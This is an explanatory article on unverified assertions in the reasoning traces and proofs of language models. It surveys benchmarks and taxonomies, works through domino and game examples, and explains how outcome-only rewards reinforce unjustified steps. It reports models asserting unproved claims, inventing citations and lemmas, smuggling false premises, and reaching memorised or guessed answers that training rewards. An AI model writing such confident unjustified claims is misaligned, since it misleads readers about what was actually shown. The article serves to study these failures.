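# Unverified assertions in the chains of thought of reasoning models

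## What an unverified assertion is

An unverified assertion is a claim that a text presents as established without an adequate proof, calculation or source. The claim may be true or false. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, often produce such claims. A model working on a tiling puzzle may write "by a colouring argument this is impossible" and continue without constructing a colouring. A model analysing a game may write "the second player wins by mirroring" and never check that the mirrored move is always available. A gap is the missing justification between such a claim and the premises it needs. Most research on gaps concerns mathematics, because readers can check whether a mathematical justification is complete.

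### Traces, write-ups and rewards

The intermediate text is called a chain of thought or a trace. It began as a prompting technique. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning or asked the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first model that developers trained to write out its reasoning unprompted.

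*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes such training in detail for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. On mathematics problems, a simple rule compared the final answer with the known correct one, and a second reward of equal weight checked that the markers were in place. Nothing else affected the score, and the developers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Under an outcome reward, a trace with a gap receives the same reward as a trace without one, provided both end in the right number.

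Readers usually see a different text, the write-up, which is the final solution or proof that the model or its developers present. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company released an edited proof and an abridged chain of thought as separate documents. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model generated the mathematics of the proof in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Two experts also used Codex to rewrite the chain of thought as a summary. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep raw traces private. An outsider who finds a bare claim in a write-up therefore often cannot tell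 whether the trace contained an argument for it.

### What counts as a justification

*Theoria* (2026), a proposal for checking informal reasoning, allows three kinds of justification for a step, each with conditions. A step may cite a theorem, a definition or a law, but the cited result must exist, apply to the situation, and be strong enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. A step may compute, for example by solving 2x + 3 = 7 to get x = 2, but it may not divide by a quantity that has not been shown to be nonzero. A step may also use a fact from the problem, but only one that the problem directly states. If the problem says "let p be prime", a step can assert that p is prime without argument, but it must justify any claim that p is odd, which is false for p = 2.

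Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, give a definition from the opposite direction. They used an AI agent to develop prompts for language models that judge olympiad proofs, and one of these prompts lists four ways for a claim to be unverified:

- it asserts a non-trivial fact with neither a proof nor a citation of a well-known result;
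- it applies a theorem without checking the theorem's hypotheses;
- it states a bound, estimate or inequality without deriving it;
- it introduces a construction and claims properties for it without demonstrating them.

Phrases such as "clearly" and "by a standard argument" do not count as justification under this prompt.

No proof spells out everything, so what counts as an unverified assertion depends on what "non-trivial" means in that list and what "adequate" means in the definition at the start. Another prompt in the same collection asks whether a step would need more justification in a competition submission, while a stricter one requires justification for every claim, "however obvious it seems", so the same line of a proof can pass under the first and fail under the second.

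*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark in which human annotators mark individual steps of model-written solutions, uses a looser rule. If a model writes that case 2 follows by a similar argument to case 1, the annotators check whether case 2 meets the assumptions of case 1 and whether the argument carries over. They are testing whether a justification exists, even if the model didn't write it out. The term "unverified assertion" follows the stricter rule in the prompt from Naik and colleagues, which requires the writer to put the argument on the page, in as much detail as the intended reader would need.

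### Truth and justification

A claim may be true or false, and the text may or may not justify it. All four combinations occur, and the expression n² + n + 41 provides an example of each. Its value is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, which makes it tempting to generalize.

| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "n² + n + 41 is always odd, because n² + n = n(n + 1) is even." | "n² + n + 41 clearly never has a prime factor below 41." |
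| **False** | "At n = 40 the value is 1681, which the standard table lists as prime." (The table has a misprint.) | "As the pattern shows, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n." |

Both claims in the right-hand column are unverified assertions. The lower one fails at n = 40, since 1681 = 41 × 41. The upper one is a theorem with a short proof, but the sentence in the table includes none of that proof. If a prime p below 41 divided the value at some n, it would also divide the value at the remainder when n is divided by p. That remainder is less than 40, so the value there is a prime of at least 41, which p cannot divide.

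A mathematical claim can be justified and still false if a source or an earlier step is wrong, even though a correct proof from true premises cannot end in a falsehood. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, multiplies out wrongly to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The last step is valid algebra, but its result is wrong because of the two earlier errors (the solution is x = 14). The same paper distinguishes a claim that does not follow from one that is provably false. For example, the facts that Sarah put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk neither establish that she lives in Philadelphia nor show that she lives elsewhere.

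An unverified assertion can leave a large gap in an argument even when it is true. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction or some added justification would repair. A true assertion made without proof can be either kind of error. The cycle double cover conjecture, for example, holds that every graph without a bridge (an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph) has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. In *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, OpenAI warned its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra that a route ending at a lemma as strong as the conjecture was not close to completion. The model then proved the conjecture, so any lemma equivalent to it was true, but asserting such a lemma without proof would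 have left the whole problem unsolved.

### A worked example with dominoes

Let (r, c) be the square in row r and column c of a board with four rows and four columns. The square is white if r + c is even and black if it is odd, as on a chessboard, so there are eight squares of each colour. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, whose values of r + c differ by one, so it covers one white square and one black square. Any k dominoes that do not overlap therefore cover k white squares and k black ones, so a region that dominoes can tile has as many white squares as black.

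Removing the opposite corners (1,1) and (4,4), which are both white, leaves six white squares and eight black ones. The counts differ, so no tiling exists. This argument is complete without trying out any arrangements.

The converse is that a tiling exists whenever the counts are equal. The colouring argument doesn't support this, because it shows only that a tiling implies equal counts. Without further proof the converse is a bare assertion, and a small example refutes it. In that example, the squares (1,2), (2,1), (3,3) and (4,4), marked × below, are removed.

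| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | white | × | white | black |
| **2** | × | white | black | white |
| **3** | white | black | × | black |
| **4** | black | white | black | × |

Removing two black squares and two white squares leaves six of each colour. But the corner (1,1) has lost its only neighbours, (1,2) and (2,1), so no domino can cover it and no tiling exists.

The converse is tempting because its conclusion is right in simpler cases. If only one white square and one black square are removed, the rest of this board can always be tiled. This can be proved with a closed loop through all sixteen squares: along the top row to (1,4), down to (2,4), left to (2,2), down to (3,2), right to (3,4), down to (4,4), left along the bottom row to (4,1), and up the first column to the start. Colours alternate along the loop, so removing one white square and one black square leaves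 one or two stretches, each with an even number of squares, which can be filled with dominoes laid end to end. With four squares missing, a stretch can have odd length, as the isolated corner does, and this argument fails. A model that writes "the counts are equal, so a tiling exists" will be right about the board missing two squares and wrong about the one with the isolated corner, but its reasoning has the same gap in both cases.

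A trace might contain the sentence "The colour counts differ, so no tiling exists" or the sentence "The colour counts agree, so a tiling exists". The two use the same grammar and vocabulary and sound equally confident, so a reader who knows the first argument may well accept the second. The reader can tell them apart only by asking for the proof that the second lacks.

### Conjectures and claims in use

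Guessing is a normal part of solving problems, and a model does its guessing in the trace. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the trace behind the unit distance result. After observing that extremal examples can be taken to be algebraic, though possibly of enormous degree, the model suggested that "maybe" this degree was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields deserved a closer look. (The public trace is a rewritten summary, so its editors may have changed the exact hedge.) Number fields, which are extensions of the rational numbers, did supply the construction. The guess left no gap because the proof establishes that suitable fields exist and counts the unit distances they produce, without relying on the guess.

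A conjecture becomes an unverified assertion when later steps use it as if someone had proved it. In the domino problem, a trace might contain the line "perhaps equal counts are enough" and, a few hundred lines later, "since equal counts guarantee a tiling", with no proof in between. A reader who starts at the second line cannot tell that the claim was ever in doubt. *Theoria* has a strict rule about facts given in the problem to prevent a similar error, in which a system adds convenient facts to its starting points. OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover proof required agents to mark a route as blocked once it stalled at a missing lemma of theorem strength, and to reject any claim that an unproved statement of a certain kind was "routine".

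### Soundness and faithfulness

A step is sound if it follows from premises that are themselves given or established. You and colleagues make this precise for a whole chain. They call the statements that the problem supplies base claims, C₁ to Cₙ, and the statements that the model adds derived claims, Cₙ₊₁ to Cₙ₊ₘ. A function E takes a list of premises and a hypothesis and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the premises entail the hypothesis. The chain is "hard-sound" if

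$$E\big((C_1, \dots, C_{n+k-1}),\, C_{n+k}\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m,$$

which means that everything before a derived claim entails it with certainty. One step from equal counts to a tiling is enough to spoil a chain about the board with four squares missing, however careful the rest may be.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) counts a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. The paper suggests testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. It suggests checking soundness, which it calls validity, by other means, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker.

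A trace can be sound without being faithful, or faithful without being sound. A model that has memorised the answer to the opposite-corners puzzle can attach the textbook colouring proof to it, which makes the trace sound but unfaithful. If a model infers a tiling from equal counts and writes that down, the trace is faithful but contains an unsound step. Researchers disagree about how far traces explain answers, and settling that requires experiments on the model. A reader able to judge the argument can find an unverified assertion from the text alone, because the gap is a defect in the argument regardless of what the model was computing when it wrote the line.

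## The forms unverified assertions take

Several research groups have sorted the mistakes in model-written mathematics into types, and most of their lists mix missing justifications with plain errors. A plain error is a wrong reason or calculation, as when a model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, whereas an unverified assertion lacks an adequate reason. A checker can find a slip in a calculation by redoing it, but where the model has written only "clearly", there is no calculation to redo, so the checker has to find a proof or ask for one.

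### Ten ways for a proof to fail

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 proof problems from school and undergraduate mathematics and gave ten reasoning models available in June 2025 one attempt at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and assigned each failed proof to one or more of ten types of failure. The definitions of these types don't separate gaps from errors, but most of the types are clearly one or the other.

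| Type | Example | Gap or plain error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | Swapping a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence | Gap |
| Vague argument | "The series obviously converges" because its terms get smaller | Gap |
| Over-generalisation | Checking n = 1, 3 and 5, then declaring the claim true for all n | Gap |
| Circular reasoning | Using the conclusion, perhaps reworded, as a premise | Gap |
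| Boundary neglect | Calling √x differentiable on [0, 1] without checking x = 0 | Gap |
| Incomplete proof | An induction that never gets from P(k) to P(k+1) | Gap |
| Wrong division into cases | Treating a function as always positive, always zero or always negative | Either |
| Weaker statement | Showing that the terms of a series tend to zero when the task is to show that the series converges | Plain error |
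| Invalid construction | Defining 1/x on all real numbers | Plain error |
| Logic violation | Deducing a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d (try 1 < 2 and 0 < 5) | Plain error |

The best model, a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of the problems, while OpenAI's o1 and the original DeepSeek-R1 proved 14%. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these accuracies reflect mid-2025. The pattern of failures was much the same for every model and at every level of difficulty. Of the four types that made up most failures, only logic violations are plain errors; the others are hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs.

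The count of incomplete proofs is probably too high. Guo and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and found that they mostly agreed, but the judge was stricter. It marked a proof incomplete if the proof used an unfamiliar theorem, even where the theorem was real and the model had applied it correctly.

*LeanPRM* (2026), a collection of 10,634 proofs with automatic labels, has a similar weakness. Its labels depend on Lean, proof-assistant software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. In 21.3% of the incorrect proofs, the first error was labeled "unjustified assumption". But in a check of 30 steps with that label, 13 were sound, and most of those had a Lean version that failed for formal reasons.

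### One label per failure

The share of gaps in a study also depends on how many labels a failed proof can have. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, gave ten models 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, with four attempts at each. Of the 4,000 attempts, 2,945 fell short of full marks, and each of these received exactly one primary reason:

| Primary reason | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | 1,213 |
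| Wrong mathematical target | 588 |
| Wrong format, or no score | 324 |
| False lemma | 290 |
| Faulty induction | 202 |
| Unjustified leap | 144 |
| Incomplete case analysis | 114 |
| Other mathematical error | 70 |

An "unjustified leap" is a crucial implication stated without enough argument, for example that a greedy choice can always be extended. Such leaps account for 4.9% of the failures, but this figure leaves out some unverified assertions. A solution that lacks a problem's central idea often has an unsupported claim where that idea should be, and the annotation counts such a solution only under "missing core mechanism".

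The "false lemma" category covers both false claims and "unsupported theorem-like" assertions, so some of the 290 cases may be lemmas that nobody refuted. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models, fell short in 174 of its 400 attempts, 23 times because of a false lemma and 8 times because of an unjustified leap.

*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) divides gaps more finely, by what is missing. It lists unsupported inferences, skipped computations and uncited nonstandard results as separate types of logical error, and it classes assumptions that the model has added to the problem as hallucinations. These categories roughly match the three kinds of justification that *Theoria* allows, since a proof can lack a citation or a computation, or it can treat as given something that the problem never stated. The division is useful in practice because the remedies differ. A reader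 can look up a result or redo a calculation, but has to compare an added assumption with the problem.

### Correct answers without a derivation

When the answer to a problem is a number or a formula, a model can get it right without deriving it. A false positive is a correct final answer reached through unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (October 2025) studied false positives from a small model they had trained with an outcome reward. Four annotators reviewed its solutions to competition problems, and the resulting list has six types of false positive.

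| Type | Example | Count | Gap or plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x ≠ 0, when the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 | Gap |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | Plain error |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Seeing that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2, 3 and concluding that it always is | 21 | Gap |
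| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 | Gap |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest area does occur for an equilateral one | 18 | Gap |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 | Plain error |

The counts add up to 131, of which 94 are for types in which a justification is missing. This is unsurprising because the sample included only solutions that ended in the right answer, and a model that skips an argument but guesses well will reach it more often than one that calculates wrongly.

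Mang and colleagues use "unverified assumptions" only for simplifying assumptions that happen to match the case that matters. The term "unverified assertion" is broader and also covers the claim, made after three trials, that n² + n is always even, and the sudden claim that x = 1003.

One of their examples contains three of the six types. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, such that

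$$g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n) + g(n+1) = f(n+1) + 1$$

for every n, where $f^k$ means f applied k times. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tried two simple pairs and rejected both. Then it wrote down the correct pair, with no derivation, which is the miracle step. It tested the pair at n = 1 and declared it a solution for all n. That claim is true and takes one line to prove, since f²(n) = n and g applied any number of times gives 1, so both sides equal n + 2. The model didn't write the line.

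The model still had to show that no other pair works, which is the hard part. It substituted its own pair into the equation, miscalculated f²(n) as n², got n² + 1 = n + 1, and observed that this isn't true for all n. It then concluded, with no argument for uniqueness, that its pair was the only solution. If the calculation had been right, it would have shown that the pair is not a solution. Mang and colleagues classify the error as outcome irrelevance because it did not change the final answer.

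Their experiments suggest that miracle steps often come from answers that a model can recall without reasoning. Larger models from 2025 also produced false positives. They were tested on 32 questions chosen because all of the small model's correct answers to them were false positives. The false positive rate was 4 in 29 for GPT-5, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 in 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The rates would presumably have been lower on randomly chosen questions.

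### Premises presented as common knowledge

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, use the term "premise smuggling" for a non-trivial claim that a model asserts without proof or citation, usually in words that make it sound like background. Such claims can be hard to spot because many true statements in research-level mathematics really are standard, and a reader from a neighbouring field can't always tell which. They started from First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research, and the mathematicians' reports on what the models got wrong. Their taxonomy has three other types: invented citations, silent replacement of the problem by an easier one, and local arguments that nobody has shown to fit together globally.

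They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were wrong and contained a smuggled premise. One question is whether the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields from quantum field theory, is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. In one run the model began from the premise that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler Gaussian one, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The premise is false in three dimensions. The model then reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer, so a reader who checked only the deductions would have found no error.

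Other smuggled premises came without any such phrase. In a proof about L-functions, the model applied a real theorem about a certain integral to one with an extra twist, which the theorem doesn't cover. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a second model judge the hits. This method found a smuggled premise in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had applied a theorem or formula outside its range without drawing attention to it.

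The sample is only eight proofs, all from one mid-range model answering three questions that were chosen because models were already known to fail on them in these ways. The finding that all eight contained a smuggled premise comes from a single manual audit. The study shows that the error exists and gives clear examples of it, but provides almost no evidence of how common it is.

A reader can at least look up an invented citation. According to the First Proof reports, several attempts at a topology question attributed nonexistent lemmas to work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. The eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash contained 22 citations and no confirmed fabrication, although six could not be matched automatically. Stronger models did worse. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports, without giving a figure, that a "high percentage" of the citations by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 in research-level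 proofs were faulty when there was no dedicated citation check. The faults included made-up theorems, wrong attributions, dead links, and real sources that didn't contain the claim.

Two proofs in Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, show how much work an invented result can do. The first problem takes positive integers a, b, c and d with no common factor and ad ≠ bc, and asks for a proof that the values of gcd(an + b, cn + d), as n varies, are exactly the divisors of some integer. The model cited "a theorem by E.J. Cohn", which asserts precisely this and even names the integer:

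$$\gcd\big(|ad - bc|,\ \gcd(a,b)\gcd(c,d)\big).$$

This theorem would leave nothing to prove, but it is false. For n + 1 and n + 3, the formula gives gcd(2, 1) = 1, so the two numbers should never share a factor greater than 1. At n = 1, however, they are 2 and 4, which share the factor 2.

The second proof relies on "a known inequality" for positive numbers,

$$\frac{a}{b} + \frac{b}{c} + \frac{c}{d} + \frac{d}{a} \ \ge\ \frac{a+b+c+d}{\sqrt[4]{abcd}}.$$

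The problem assumes that abcd = 1 and that a + b + c + d is greater than the left side of the inequality. If the inequality were true, no numbers could satisfy both assumptions, and there would be nothing to prove. The inequality fails at a = 27, b = 3, c = 1/3 and d = 1/27, where the left side is about 27.0 and the right side is about 30.4.

Gaps also tend to appear where proof is most needed. An and colleagues observed that models often recognise the hard step of a research proof and then pass over it with "clearly, X holds", while proving routine lemmas in great detail. Counting justified lines would therefore overstate how rigorous such a proof is.

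### Invented features of the problem

Some unverified assertions are about the problem itself. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave reasoning models a graph, with every edge listed in the prompt, and asked whether its vertices could be coloured so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The main set had 500 eight-vertex graphs to be coloured with four colours, and 306 had a valid colouring. Each graph was given to the models five times as a mathematics problem and five times as a story about friends who don't want to wear the same colour shirt.

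Most wrong answers declared a colourable graph impossible to colour, and in many of them the model's text mentioned an edge that was not in the prompt. An extra edge can make a colourable graph impossible to colour. For example, if every pair of five vertices is joined except one, four colours are enough because the two unjoined vertices can share a colour. Joining that pair makes a fifth colour necessary, so a model that reasons from the invented edge will correctly deduce, from a false premise, that four colours are not enough.

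Each time a model wrongly answered "impossible", Heyman and Zylberberg checked whether the answer would have been right if the edges it invented had existed. The answer would have been right in 33 of 39 cases for DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematical version and in 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the version with friends, but in only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting on the mathematical version. Invented edges explain nearly all of these errors for some models and a small part for others.

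A trace may not show what led a model to its answer, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on reading traces. The edge the models invented most often was the one between the last two vertices, 6 and 7, so the new test used graphs that have a valid colouring but would lose it if that edge were added. Error rates rose for almost every model. The models tested dated from late 2024 and early 2025. At their highest reasoning settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made almost no errors on the original set, but they invented edges again on larger graphs.

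Unverified assertions about the contents of the prompt are the easiest form to check. For example, only the list in the prompt could justify "6 and 7 are joined", so a reader can check the claim there.

### Claimed constructions

A solution can prove that an object exists by describing it and showing that it has the required properties. Models sometimes name a pattern instead. Zhang and colleagues give an example from GPT-5.5, on a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest possible number of uphill paths on an n × n board filled with the numbers from 1 to n². An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than all its neighbours' and moves at each step to a neighbouring cell with a larger number.

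GPT-5.5 proved correctly that there are always at least 2n(n − 1) + 1. To show that some board has no more than that, it needed a set of non-adjacent cells whose removal leaves a tree (a connected shape without closed loops). It wrote that "the standard zig-zag deletion pattern" provides one, and described the pattern as deleting one cell from each 2 × 2 square in such a way that the result has the required properties.

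That explanation mostly repeats the goal. Its one concrete instruction, to delete a cell from each 2 × 2 square, isn't enough to identify the pattern. On a 3 × 3 board, a reader could follow it by deleting the four corners, which leaves a tree in the shape of a plus sign, or by deleting only the centre, which leaves a ring of eight cells that is not a tree. The model judge gave the proof 6 points out of 7. *ComBench* also requires models to write out a construction so that a program can test it. GPT-5.5 failed this part, which cut its score to 1.

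### Claimed strategies

In one domino game, two players take turns covering two empty neighbouring squares of a board, and whoever cannot move loses. Mirroring means placing a domino where the opponent's last one would land if the board were turned 180 degrees. The claim "The second player wins by mirroring" covers every way the game could go, so a few sample moves can't establish it.

On a board with four rows and four columns, the half-turn sends the square (r, c) to (5 − r, 5 − c). After each reply by the second player the occupied squares form a symmetric pattern. If the first player then finds two empty squares, their images are empty too. The reply could still fail if the first player's new domino overlapped its own image. That would require one of two things:

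- A square of the domino is its own image. This can't happen, because r = 5 − r has no solution in whole numbers.
- The two squares of the domino are each other's images. This can't happen either, because (r, c) and (5 − r, 5 − c) differ in both coordinates, while neighbouring squares differ in only one.

The second player therefore always has a reply. Every domino fills two of the sixteen squares, so the game ends after at most eight moves, and the first player gets stuck.

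The claim that the second player wins is false on a board with four rows and five columns. The half-turn sends (r, c) to (5 − r, 6 − c), so it swaps the squares (2, 3) and (3, 3). The first player can begin with the domino that covers both, which the second player cannot mirror because it is its own image. No other domino on this board overlaps its image, so the first player can mirror every later move and win.

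The second player wins on a 3 × 3 board, but mirroring fails there because the first player can cover the centre square, which is its own image. Every domino on this board lies inside one of the four 2 × 2 corner blocks, so the second player can reply by filling the rest of that block. This leaves five squares in an L shape. These squares always take exactly two more dominoes, so the second player places the last one.

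A trace could contain the sentence about mirroring for any of these boards. It would be correct for 4 × 4 and false for 4 × 5, and for 3 × 3 it would name the right winner and the wrong strategy. To justify it, a proof must show that

- every reply the strategy calls for is legal;
- the strategy has a reply to every move the opponent could make;
- the game ends, and ends in a win.

If a player can also win in the middle of the game, the proof has to rule out that the opponent does so first.

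Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model never showed that its strategy ends in a win. The problem is to prove that the second player can force a win in a game where two players take turns writing an S or an O in an empty square of a row of 2,000. The first to complete SOS in three consecutive squares wins, and a full row without SOS is a draw. The researchers hid key steps of a solution and had a model fill them in, so the model wrote only part of the text.

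The solution depends on a trap: an S, two empty squares and another S. Whoever writes in one of the two empty squares allows the opponent to complete SOS in the other. The model had to explain how the second player gets a trap onto the board. It wrote that she places an S three squares from an existing one or, if that isn't possible, makes a safe move. It then wrote that she can always construct a trap because the row has 2,000 squares.

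The safe move in this solution is always an O. If the first player writes only O's, the second player never has an S to build on, so she keeps making the safe move and also writes only O's. No S ever appears, and the game is a draw.

The theorem is still true. The second player can begin by writing an S far from the ends of the row and from the first player's letter, and the first player can't spoil both sides of it with a single reply. The model's proof leaves out this idea and gives the remark about 2,000 squares instead. A checking model without special training accepted the proof, although it noted that the trap strategy was "not fully detailed". The version that Yang and colleagues had trained rejected it, in part because the proof didn't cover the first player's replies.

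A strategy can also be a plan for a proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on formal logic problems whose proofs software can check line by line. Frontier models often had a good plan even when they made mistakes carrying it out. But a plan alone is not a justification. A plan such as "assume the opposite and derive a contradiction from the premises" fits many theorems, so a checker who looks only for false statements will find nothing wrong with it.

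## Why training produces unverified assertions

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes a model's rewarded responses more likely. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this as the standard way to obtain strong reasoning, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the dominant algorithm. The method works only where a program can check the result, which excludes most proof problems. Competitions such as the AIME supply many suitable problems because, as *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) notes, they evaluate only the final number and don't require a rigorous proof.

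### One reward for the whole response

In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each problem, and the algorithm compares them with one another. Let $r_i$ be the reward of response i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The algorithm applies this one number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. A positive advantage makes all those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

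Suppose a problem asks for the largest number of kings that fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard if no two kings may stand on touching squares, even diagonally. The answer is 16. A model might write these four responses:

| Response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places 16 kings, then divides the board into sixteen 2 × 2 blocks and observes that no block can hold two kings | 16 | 1 | +1 |
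| Places 16 kings, then writes "clearly no arrangement does better" | 16 | 1 | +1 |
| Gives the block argument but miscounts the blocks | 14 | 0 | −1 |
| Places 12 kings, then writes "clearly no arrangement does better" | 12 | 0 | −1 |

Here μ and σ are both 0.5. The first two responses have the same advantage, although only the first proves that 17 kings won't fit. The third response contains the same proof idea, but training makes that response less likely because of a counting error.

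Training reinforces the sentence "clearly no arrangement does better" in the second response and discourages it in the fourth. Over many problems, the sentence becomes more or less likely depending on how often the number next to it is right, so a model that guesses well will keep writing it.

Over many responses, training reinforces correct steps more than the third response suggests, because a step that makes the right answer more likely appears more often in rewarded responses than in penalised ones. But once a model has settled on 16, the block argument can no longer improve the answer, so including it doesn't affect the reward.

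### Wrong steps in rewarded solutions

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a single reward misjudges individual steps. They sampled 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to problems from a widely used training set. The model ran in its non-thinking mode, without a long trace. The researchers divided each solution into steps, and a language model judged each step in the light of the steps before it. Their counts cover 997 solutions:

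| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | At least one wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong | All right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

The 388 solutions with a right answer contained 1,928 steps, of which 350 (18.2%) were wrong, and half of these solutions had at least one wrong step. An outcome reward would reinforce the wrong steps along with the right ones. The solutions with a wrong answer contained 3,252 steps, of which 1,622 (49.9%) were right, and an outcome reward would penalise those right steps.

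The judge was looking for wrong steps rather than gaps in the reasoning, so the 18.2% includes arithmetic errors and may leave out true claims that lack a proof. The solutions are also short, at about five steps each. In a long trace, a model can make an error and correct it later, so the percentages there could be quite different.

### Answers available without reasoning

A model can earn rewards for unjustified answers only if its guesses are often right. Mang and colleagues, who compiled the list of six types of false positive, tested how often their small model could produce the right answer without reasoning. They made it output only the final answer and used beam search, which keeps the most probable candidates, to obtain 64 answers per problem. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model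 had taken a miracle step (a sudden jump to the correct result) and 63% for problems with other types of false positive.

Mang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is probably a significant contributor. The model may have seen the question and its answer during pretraining, and may recall the answer without being able to derive it. They reach this conclusion by arguing against three other explanations.

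Alternatively, the problems may be simple enough to solve without written reasoning. This is unlikely for the competition problems in AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, since the model solves fewer than 20% of them in a single attempt even when it writes out its reasoning. The explanation is more plausible for the study's two easier benchmarks, MATH500 and AMC 2023.

Lucky guesses can't account for much. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench answers can be formulas, intervals or functions, which are even harder to guess.

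The remaining explanation is that the model uses rules of thumb to turn the numbers in a question into plausible answers. Mang and colleagues think this is also insufficient, because the candidate answers spread over a wide range that differs from problem to problem, and because the success rates on the benchmarks are comparable. The second reason is weak because the rates range from 33% to 73%. The candidates they publish also look very much like products of rules of thumb, which counts against the first reason.

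In one AIME problem, for example, a triangle's circumscribed circle has radius 13, and the answer is 468, or 36 × 13. Twelve of the thirteen candidate answers listed for it are multiples of 13. In another problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to find how many starting sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. The answer is 809, which is two fifths of 2,024, rounded down. The candidates include exactly a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024 (1,012, 506 and 1,518), and numbers within one of a third, two thirds and a fifth (675, 1,350 and 404). A model could arrive at 809 by trying simple fractions, without knowing the winning strategy or having seen the problem before.

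Memorisation may still play a part, since the AIME 2024 problems and their answers were public well before the model's release. The gap between 83% and 63% would appear whether the model remembered the answers or guessed them easily, because neither requires a derivation. The gap also probably rests on few problems, as the sample contained only 21 miracle steps. A better test would use problems published after the model's training data was collected. Whether the model remembers or guesses makes little difference to training, though, because an outcome reward reinforces the jump to the answer in both cases.

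### Shortcuts on Putnam problems

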